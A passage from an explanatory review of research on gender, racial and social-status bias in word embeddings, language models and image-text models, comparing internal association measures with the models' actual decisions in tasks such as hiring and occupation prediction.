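Some of what remained was ordinary subject matter. Words that leaned female included "breastfeeding" and "diets", and words that leaned male included "teammates" and "knee surgery". Any method that made these words indistinguishable would destroy much of their meaning. But words such as "receptionist" and "captain" also stayed near other words with the same gender stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg argue that a program for sorting CVs could learn from such words to favour men, though they did not build one.

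#### Why both results can be true

The theorem guarantees that each neutral word is linked equally to the listed male and female words. Gonen and Goldberg measured how the neutral words relate to one another. In the following example, the first entry is the gender direction and the third reflects the kind of work.

| Word | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−3, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
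| receptionist | (−2, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| engineer | (3, 1, −2) | (0, 1, −2) |
| captain | (2, 1, −2) | (0, 1, −2) |

If "he" is at (2, 1, 0) and "she" is at (−2, 1, 0), all four corrected words have a dot product of 1 with both. But "nurse" has a cosine of 1 with "receptionist" and −0.6 with "engineer", so a classifier could still use the third entry to separate stereotypically female jobs from stereotypically male ones.

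Text that was balanced in the theorem's sense could have the same pattern. "Nurse" would appear equally often near "he" and "she" but could still appear mostly near "receptionist". Meeting all the theorem's conditions would therefore not have prevented Gonen and Goldberg's result.

Projection eliminates the score for the listed words but removes only part of the gender information that a system could use. *Choose Your Lenses* warns that better internal scores can give an illusion of success. About a third of the papers it reviewed reported only internal measures.

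### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether a less biased language model leads to fairer systems after fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa to predict occupations from Bias in Bios biographies with the pronouns removed. They also used it to judge whether comments by Wikipedia editors were toxic, and looked at 50 terms for social groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

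They used two internal scores, neither of them WEAT. For occupations, the score was the difference between the probabilities the model gave "she" and "he" in sentences such as "… is a surgeon". For social groups, it was how negative the model's suggestions were for the missing word in sentences such as "Muslim people are …". They compared the occupation score with the ratio of recall for women to recall for men in each occupation, and the group score with how often the system wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned each group.

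They then changed the model before fine-tuning in three ways:

- They replaced all its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned from pretraining.
- They added random noise to its word vectors.
- They removed bias directions from its vectors with SentDebias, a form of projection, at strengths up to 50 times the normal setting.

For occupations, none of these changes made much difference to the outcome. The pattern of gaps across occupations had a correlation with the original pattern of 0.93 with random weights and 0.96 with the strongest projection. At every projection strength, the system was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the surgeon was male.

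The results on the toxicity task were less clear. Random weights or noise reduced the typical bias modestly but did not reduce the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". Random weights also cut accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, so the two systems are hard to compare.

#### What explained the original correlation

In the unmodified model, internal scores correlated with outcomes, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for social groups. Steed and colleagues used a regression to compare the internal scores with patterns in the fine-tuning data. A 10% rise in the share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recall. Reducing the internal gap by 0.3, as projection did for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

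In the toxicity task, a 10% rise in the share of a group's mentions that were toxic was associated with 6.3% more false alarms, and a rise of one standard deviation in the internal score with 3.7% more. The fine-tuning data therefore explained most of the correlation in both tasks. This would be expected if the same stereotypes appeared in the pretraining text and the task data.

But correcting the task data didn't remove the bias either. When the team balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the new gaps correlated with the old ones at 0.94. When they deleted every comment that mentioned one of the 50 terms, the pretrained model's biases still correlated with the original ones at 0.93. The correlation fell to 0.09 only when they deleted those comments and also used a model without pretraining.

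Either pretraining or task data can therefore produce the bias on its own. A model with random initial weights learned it from task data with only a few mentions of a term, and a pretrained model kept it when the task data had no mentions. So it is risky to conclude that pretraining has no effect just because changing it alone made little difference.

Other experiments have had more success. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers fine-tuned a model to reduce bias, replaced its final layer, and fine-tuned it again without that goal. They concluded that this approach can reduce bias in the later system. Retraining the model can change much more of what the system uses than removing a few directions does.

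*The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that changing the bias in the input embeddings of a small, older type of language model also changed its bias in later tasks. The change may have been more effective because that model's input embeddings stored gender information in a small, easily located part.

### Reducing bias during fine-tuning

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov made RoBERTa's decisions fairer by changing the task data, then checked whether the model's vectors had also changed.

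For occupation prediction, researchers balanced the numbers of men and women in each job by deleting (undersampling) or repeating (oversampling) biographies, or removed first names and gendered words (scrubbing). They then froze the model's vectors and retrained only its final layer on the original data. If the vectors no longer contained the information behind the bias, the bias should not return.

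In the table, "recoverable gender" is the score of the small classifier that predicts gender from the vectors. "Bias" is the correlation, across occupations, between the recall gap and the share of women in the job. A bias of 0 would mean the gaps did not follow the gender balance of the jobs.

| Change to the data | Recoverable gender | CEAT score | Bias after fine-tuning | Bias after retraining the final layer |
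|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampling | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Undersampling | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Undersampling more than halved the bias, but retraining the final layer on the original data brought most of it back. The vectors still contained the gender information, which the final layer had merely stopped using. CEAT, the association test that samples natural sentences, gave the same score with and without undersampling, even though undersampling had made the decisions fairer.

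The result also depends on the measure of bias. Another measure compared how reliable the system's predictions were for men and women. On that measure, undersampling reduced the bias from 9.45 to 1.22, and retraining the final layer raised it only to 1.32.

Scrubbing removed the most gender information but barely changed the recall gaps. The amount of gender information that can be recovered therefore doesn't directly measure unfairness, since a system may base its decisions on a small part of that information or on related cues.

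Orgad and colleagues also trained only the final layer on the undersampled data, which left RoBERTa and its vectors unchanged. The bias measure was then just 0.15, so a system can become fairer without any change in its representation.

For pronoun resolution, adding gender-swapped copies of the training sentences reduced the F1 gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences from 6.63 to 2.30 and made gender harder to recover from the vectors. Retraining the final layers on the original data raised the gap only to 3.67. In this task, the correction did change some of the information the system used.

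### Gender-neutral captions

In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) extended the pretraining of three families of image-text models (LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP) by one pass through a set of captioned images. During this pass, they gradually replaced gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, so "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog".

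To test the models' internal bias, researchers hid the gendered words in captions and had the models fill them in. After the extra training, one version of LXMERT chose a neutral word about 37% of the time, up from 20%. The researchers also fine-tuned the models to answer questions about images and match images with captions.

After fine-tuning, differences in performance between images of men, women and people of unspecified gender mostly shrank. For the same version of LXMERT, the largest gap fell by 4.5 percentage points on one set of questions but rose by 0.4 points on another. Overall performance changed little in most tasks, but one version of LXMERT's score for finding images fell from 54.4% to 50.2%.

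Cabello and colleagues also measured whether the fine-tuned models exaggerated links between gender and particular answers. Neutral captions had no consistent effect. On one set of questions, they reduced the exaggeration in ALBEF but increased it in BLIP. The team concluded that bias in the pretrained models and bias after fine-tuning are independent.

The team's results suggest a narrower conclusion, because neutral training reduced performance gaps in many cases. It changed what the models learned as well as their scores, but helped with one kind of unfairness more than another. The extra training may also have contributed. Using a control version trained on ordinary captions, the team found that most of LXMERT's gain in overall performance came from the longer training. Most of the comparisons also rely on a single run.

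### Following an effect through a model

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through one part of a system. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias in GPT-2 and other language models. The analysis works by changing a model's activations, the vectors the model computes at each layer while processing an input.

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a mechanic and answers "yes" with a probability of 0.8 when asked if there is a male mechanic, but 0.4 when asked if there is a female one. A researcher repeats the second question, replacing one layer's activations with those from the first, and the probability rises to 0.5. That layer therefore carries 0.1 of the 0.4 difference, and the other 0.3 passes through other parts of the model.

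*Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) used this kind of analysis on an image-text model. Masking gender in the images reduced the paper's measure of bias by 32.57% on one set of pictures and 12.98% on another. Changing only the image encoder's activations had about 53% of the effect of masking. Because these changes remove information that the model uses, their effects are better evidence of cause than a lower association score is.

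Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect layer by layer in several newer models that answer questions about pictures. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing the activations of the last language layer accounted for 65% of the total effect on one dataset, while each of the vision layers tested accounted for about 34%. (The shares overlap, because an effect can pass through several layers in turn.)

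The two studies changed different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether images or language matter more. *Images Speak Louder than Words* masked gender in the picture, while Zhao and colleagues changed a gendered word in the question, which would naturally affect the language layers. In one of their models, InstructBLIP, the vision layers had almost no effect when the question named an occupation but the largest effect when it didn't.

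Mediation also doesn't reliably show which layer to correct. Zhao and colleagues weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time. The layer with the second-largest mediated effect changed the bias measure by only 0.003, while a vision layer with a little over half that effect changed it by 0.183. They report a correlation of 0.33 between the mediated effect and the change in bias, but their published values give about −0.18 when the size of the mediated effect is used. With six layers, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

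The bias measure is also hard to interpret. It is the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, and Zhao and colleagues count an increase as an improvement. They acknowledge that weakening the vision layers may simply have impaired the model's image recognition.

### Editing activations directly

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) edited CLIP without fine-tuning it. CLIP labels photographs by similarity, and the version they used has 384 attention heads, small units that combine information from different parts of a picture. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

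They looked for heads whose output was closer to words for a gender than to words for an occupation. They then replaced the output of each of four heads with its average over all the pictures, so it no longer varied between pictures. Their measure of the link between gender and predicted occupation, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly. Replacing the output of random heads from the same layers did not have the same effect.

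The edit removes information that the system uses, so it is evidence of a causal effect, but bias fell by only about 5%. The team also chose its selection thresholds using the same pictures, which could exaggerate the improvement. They warn that removing a head can push predictions towards another group's stereotype instead of making the model neutral. Similar edits for age had weaker and less consistent effects.

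Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reduced bias much more in language models that decide whom to interview. The models had shown little bias on simple prompts that told them not to discriminate. When the prompts also described a real company or a highly selective hiring process, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

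They edited four open models as follows:

1. They took a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged each layer's activations for White and Black people, and for men and women.
2. They used the differences between these averages to find a race direction and a gender direction in each layer.
3. While the model read a CV, they set every activation's component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

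For example, if the average component was 6 for White people and 2 for Black people, they set it to 4 for everyone. Ordinary projection would set it to 0, which can be far from the model's normal range. In early trials, setting it to 0 severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned a historically Black college, although Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction without using colleges. On a standard exam of general knowledge, the edit lowered three models' scores by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7.

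This is strong evidence that information along these directions affected the decisions. But Karvonen and Marks removed the models' means of distinguishing the groups, whatever the models associated with each one, so the result isn't evidence that unpleasant associations caused the decisions. The gaps also favoured Black candidates, whereas White names are closer to "pleasant" in most of the significant racial results from word vectors.

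Removing information about race may not help in every task. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that suppressing sensitive concepts can make a language model less able to recognise bias, and so increase implicit bias. The two findings are compatible because a model can compare CVs fairly without knowing the applicants' race, but may need to recognise that a sentence is about race to avoid completing it with a stereotype.

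Training a model to give better answers can also leave its representation unchanged. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. Inside the network, jobs such as florist and nurse had female associations, yet some or most of the models answered "male" when they had to choose. This pattern was present before the models' final training, which amplified it. An image search that used the vectors directly would bypass the trained answers, so the female associations could still affect its results.

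## Do associations in chat models carry over to their decisions?

Associations carry over to some decisions, mainly when a chat model has to choose between two people and has little other information about them. When models scored candidates one at a time on explicit evidence, strong associations had almost no effect on the scores.

Researchers often can't run an embedding test on a chat model, because the companies behind the best-known models sell access to the models' text but not to their internal vectors. Vectors may also be a poor guide to a chat model's answers, since developers train it further to avoid offensive ones. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used written prompts to measure associations. GPT-4, one of the models they tested, had seemed unbiased on existing tests. One of these was BBQ,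 a set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. When a question gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

### Sorting words by prompt

In the team's word association test, the model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about home and work. It has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

(Julia's home words / all Julia's words) + (Ben's work words / all Ben's words) − 1

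Suppose there are seven home words and seven work words. The model gives Julia six home words and two work words, and gives Ben one home word and five work words. The score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or 0.58. A perfectly stereotyped list scores 1, and a perfectly reversed one scores −1.

Unlike the IAT, this test doesn't measure reaction times. The model sees the whole list at once, so it could notice two kinds of words and sort them by kind, which a person under time pressure has little chance to do. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) argues that the test is indirect rather than implicit, because "implicit" should refer to automatic mental processes. The researchers gave people a version of the test to find out whether they answered automatically or reasoned deliberately about categories. Bai and colleagues use "implicit" only for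 the indirect method and warn against comparing their scores with human IAT scores.

The prompted test also differs from WEAT in that it records only which name the model wrote, while WEAT uses the size of each cosine. A model that always writes the likelier name gets the same score whether Julia is slightly or much more likely than the other name for every home word.

### Two people and two roles

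In the second task, the relative decision test, the model assigns people to roles. In one version, it writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running workshops on home and on management, and then recommends which workshop each should lead. A decision that follows the stereotype or disadvantages the marginalised group counts as 1 and the opposite decision counts as 0, so an average of 0.5 means no bias.

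Bai and colleagues ran both tasks on eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2. They used 21 stereotypes and 33,600 different prompts. In the main run, the average was 0.24 for associations and 0.65 for decisions. The table shows the averages across models for some of the stereotypes.

| Groups compared | Association (0 = no bias) | Decision (0.5 = no bias) |
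|---|---|---|
| The words "black" and "white" | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Skin tone | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Disability | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Age | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Women and men, home and career | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Women and men, humanities and science | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Black and White names | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Asian and White names | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| Gay and straight people | −0.12 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to the word "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". The prompt didn't mention people, so some of this result may come from the colours' symbolism, as in "a black mood". Names don't carry that symbolism, and they showed almost no association with pleasantness. But they included surnames such as Johnson and Miller, which are weak signals of race.

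The two columns are almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of about −0.10 between the averages in the supplement across all 21 stereotypes. The names produced no association but some of the most biased decisions. One explanation is that the association task for names used pleasant and unpleasant words, while the decision task was about who should apply for an executive job and who for a secretarial one. The models also refused about 20% of the decision prompts, especially those about guilt and weapons, which makes the averages for different stereotypes harder to compare because they cover different sets of models.

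Individual scores were also unstable. In the supplement, Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4's association score for Hispanic names was 0.89 in a pilot and 0.00 in the main run. The score for Arab and Muslim names went from 0.56 to −1, then to 0.21 when they reworded the prompt.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a statistics blog post about an early version of the study, Jessica (2024) argues that such results shouldn't surprise anyone. Further training changes a model's answers mainly to prompts like those used in that training, and there are enormously many other possible prompts. The size of a bias therefore depends on which prompts a researcher samples, and there is no agreed way to sample them. She suggests asking how often a task is likely to come up in real use.

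Later models also respond differently to direct and indirect questions. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the word association test in English and Spanish on seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when researchers asked them directly, but in the word association test they mostly paired positive words with "cisgender" and negative words with "transgender".

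### Did prompts predict decisions better than embeddings?

To compare the two tasks more closely, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both in one prompt. The model sorted the words, wrote the profiles and then made the decision. Because they could not access GPT-4's vectors, they calculated WEAT scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models.

The prompted scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the embedding scores across individual prompts, and 0.72 when the team averaged the prompts for each stereotype. Both kinds of score predicted decisions, but the prompted scores had a higher correlation with them (0.35) than the embedding scores did (0.19). In the published regression, a rise of 1 in the prompted score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. The regression gives a probability of about 61% when the score is 0 and 81% when it is 1.

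The prompted score still left most of the variation in decisions unexplained. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit where 0 means that a predictor adds nothing, was 0.097, compared with 0.015 for the embedding score.

The comparison also favours the prompted score in two ways. GPT-4 could see its own word list when it made the decision, so after writing "home – Julia", it may have chosen Julia for the home workshop to stay consistent. The embedding scores came from different models, which may have had different training data.

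A smaller experiment with Llama 3 8B removed the second problem, because the team could read that model's vectors. The prompted scores again predicted decisions (p = 0.03), while WEAT scores from the last layer didn't (p = 0.68). But when the team averaged the results for each stereotype, WEAT scores from a middle layer had a correlation of 0.73 with the prompted scores, compared with 0.30 for the last layer. The team tested only the last layer against decisions, so WEAT scores from a different layer might have predicted them.

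Bai and colleagues write that the link between associations and decisions "serves primarily as a sanity check", because they built the decisions from the same groups and words as the association test. As with WinoBias and word vectors, matching the two tasks this closely produces a link, but that link doesn't show that the association score would predict an unrelated decision.

### Strong associations and equal scores

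*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested decisions that were less like the association task. It compared ten elite Chilean surnames, which are often found among wealthy families in Santiago, with ten common ones. It also included ten rare surnames to check whether models were only reacting to unusual names.

In the association test, a model divided 100 points of probability among possible universities or types of secondary school, ranked by status, for a person with a given surname. Its score was the average number of points it gave to the high-status options.

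For the decisions, the model scored 192 invented profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main instructions specified the weight of each. The model scored each profile with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name, so any consistent difference in scores had to come from the name.

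Eight models gave 1,032 answers each, or 8,256 in total. The table shows how much higher elite surnames scored than common ones. The last column gives the difference in decision scores, in standard deviations.

| Model | Association gap (points out of 100) | Decision gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
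| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

The association gap was significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. Elite surnames also scored significantly higher than rare ones in all eight models, so rarity doesn't explain the result.

A decision gap that isn't statistically significant could still be large if the data are noisy. Abdullah X therefore decided in advance that a gap below 0.10 standard deviations would be too small to matter, then tested whether the plausible range for each model's gap fell within that limit. It did for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and Qwen. The results for the two GPT models were too uncertain to show whether it did. Llama 4 Maverick had the only significant gap, which was small and favoured elite surnames.

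Another version of the test let models answer that a surname was not enough to judge by, and four of the eight did so every time. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the others.

#### What eight models can show

Across the eight models, the association gap and the decision gap had a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.63). With only eight points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or negative.

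Even the sign of the correlation depends on the units. The published correlation uses raw score differences, although the models used the scoring scale very differently. Llama 4 Maverick's scores differed from those the evidence supported by an average of 58 points, and Gemini's by 1.4. With the standardised gaps in the table, the correlation is about −0.19.

The near-zero decision gaps are much better evidence than the correlation. Gemini and Claude had the strongest associations, and elite surnames made practically no difference to the scores they gave. If most models have almost no gap, most of the remaining variation between them is noise, which no association score could predict.

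The study has other limits. Abdullah X planned repeat runs and an English version but cancelled them because the project had spent $7.10, more than the preset limit of $6.75. The study's "latent" association is an answer the model had to give, not a measurement of the model's vectors. The association also concerns schools and universities, not merit, and a model could link elite surnames to private schools without linking private schools to being a better candidate.

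### How much does the evidence matter?

In the relative decision test, the model's only information about the two people was what it had written about them. When it recommended Julia for the home workshop, it could cite the interest in family life that it had just made up for her. The Chilean profiles, by contrast, contained the same evidence for every surname.

The form of the decision affects the size of the bias too. If a model has to choose between two nearly equal people, a slight preference can turn into a large bias. A small gap in cosine similarity can have the same effect when a shortlist is crowded.

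This doesn't fully explain the Chilean result, because those models gave scores instead of choosing a winner. Even a small bonus for elite surnames would have appeared in the scores, however strongly the evidence pointed one way. In most of the models, the surname apparently added almost nothing to the scores.

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the comparison by asking GPT-4 for a yes or no about only one person. Bias fell but did not disappear. On a scale from 0 (always no) to 1 (always yes), GPT-4 scored 0.97 for giving favourable roles to people from marginalised groups and 0.93 for giving them to people from favoured groups. For unfavourable roles, the scores were 0.85 and 0.59, so the main remaining difference was that GPT-4 was less likely to give these roles to people from favoured groups.

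We can't attribute the contrast between the two studies to evidence alone, because they also used different generations of models, different social groups and different kinds of association. Wilson and Caliskan's CV experiments also suggest that evidence matters, since names had more influence when a CV contained little else. But Karvonen and Marks still found gaps when they used full CVs in realistic hiring prompts.

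### Differences inside the model that don't reach its answers

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, compared internal associations with outputs in three small open models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They measured how expert a model considered the person asking a question:

1. They averaged the model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and did the same for sentences typical of beginners.
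2. They subtracted the second average from the first to get an expertise direction, **e**.
3. They gave the model professional questions followed by a detail about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman".
4. They took the model's vector at the end of the prompt, **h**, and calculated how far it pointed in the expertise direction: E = **h** · **e** / |**e**|.
5. They measured the reading level of the model's answer, on the assumption that a model writes more complex text for an expert.

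The questions covered 20 occupations, with 100 for each. The expertise score gave sensible results in simple cases. It was higher for adults than for children, and higher when a person's stated job matched the question.

The score also varied with race, gender and income, but not always in line with stereotypes. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. Reading levels varied with income in all three models, but hardly varied with race or gender.

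When users also stated a relevant occupation, the internal differences generally shrank in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, as did the differences in those models' answers. In Gemma-2-9B, however, the internal differences often grew.

Internal scores and reading levels are hard to compare because they have different units, and reading level is a crude sign of what a model associates with a user. An answer could be condescending or leave out useful details without using shorter words. A caption in the paper reports no significant differences by gender or race, but it is unclear whether this includes the internal scores.

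Fuentes and Mueller then gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job, with names that indicated race and gender. They found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. Editing the activations along the expertise direction did change hiring rates. In Gemma-2-9B, pushing the activations towards "novice" reduced the share of candidates hired from 78% to 53%.

This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but the edit may be much larger than the natural difference between two groups. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the model was probably basing its decisions on something else. It also accepted 95% of candidates, so acceptance rates could not differ much between groups.

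### The association also depends on the prompt

An association that a researcher measures with one prompt may be weaker when the model makes a decision in response to a different prompt. In a small experiment, Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people from all groups equally, and its average word association score fell from 0.40 to 0.24.

In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt can also change a model's internal associations. They showed four open models descriptions of a person that combined 12 characteristics, such as race, age and education. They then asked each model to reconsider the description without relying on stereotypes.

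The researchers measured pleasantness by using the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 tests to find a direction in the model's vectors, then calculating where the vector for "person" lay along it. Asking the model to reconsider reduced the variance across descriptions by an average of 73% to 88%, depending on the model. Variance uses squared distances, so a 73% fall in variance is a fall of about 48% in the standard deviation.

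Zhang and colleagues also report that bias grew for some characteristics in every model. Their measure for a single characteristic divides the gap between two groups by the standard deviation across all descriptions, much as WEAT's effect size does. If the gap fell from 0.20 to 0.15 while the standard deviation fell from 0.40 to 0.20, the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the groups had moved closer together. Some of the reported growth could therefore come from a smaller standard deviation.

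### Hidden risk or unused knowledge?

Fuentes and Mueller treat the internal differences as a hidden risk. They point out that hostile prompts and further training can bring back behaviour that developers had trained a model to avoid, and suggest the same could happen with biases. A company that tested only the model's answers would have no warning.

Abdullah X stresses that a model can also encode a stereotype without using it in its decisions. Information about which surnames are common among wealthy Chileans helps a model answer questions about Chilean society, and a model without it would not necessarily make fairer decisions. Bai and colleagues likewise don't consider a model with no associations ideal, since it might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

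The two readings are compatible, because an association may affect a model's decisions in one task but not in another. The Chilean study supports the second reading for scoring detailed profiles, while the relative decision test shows that models make stereotyped choices when they have little other information. Neither study supports the assumption that a model's answers are always fairer than its vectors. Some of the image-reading models described earlier answered "male" even for jobs that had female associations inside the network.

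A direct test would keep the same model and candidates and remove evidence from their profiles one piece at a time. If the groups' scores stayed equal even when the profiles were nearly empty, that would suggest that the model doesn't use the association. If a gap opened as evidence was removed, the association would be a risk for any employer who used the model on short applications.
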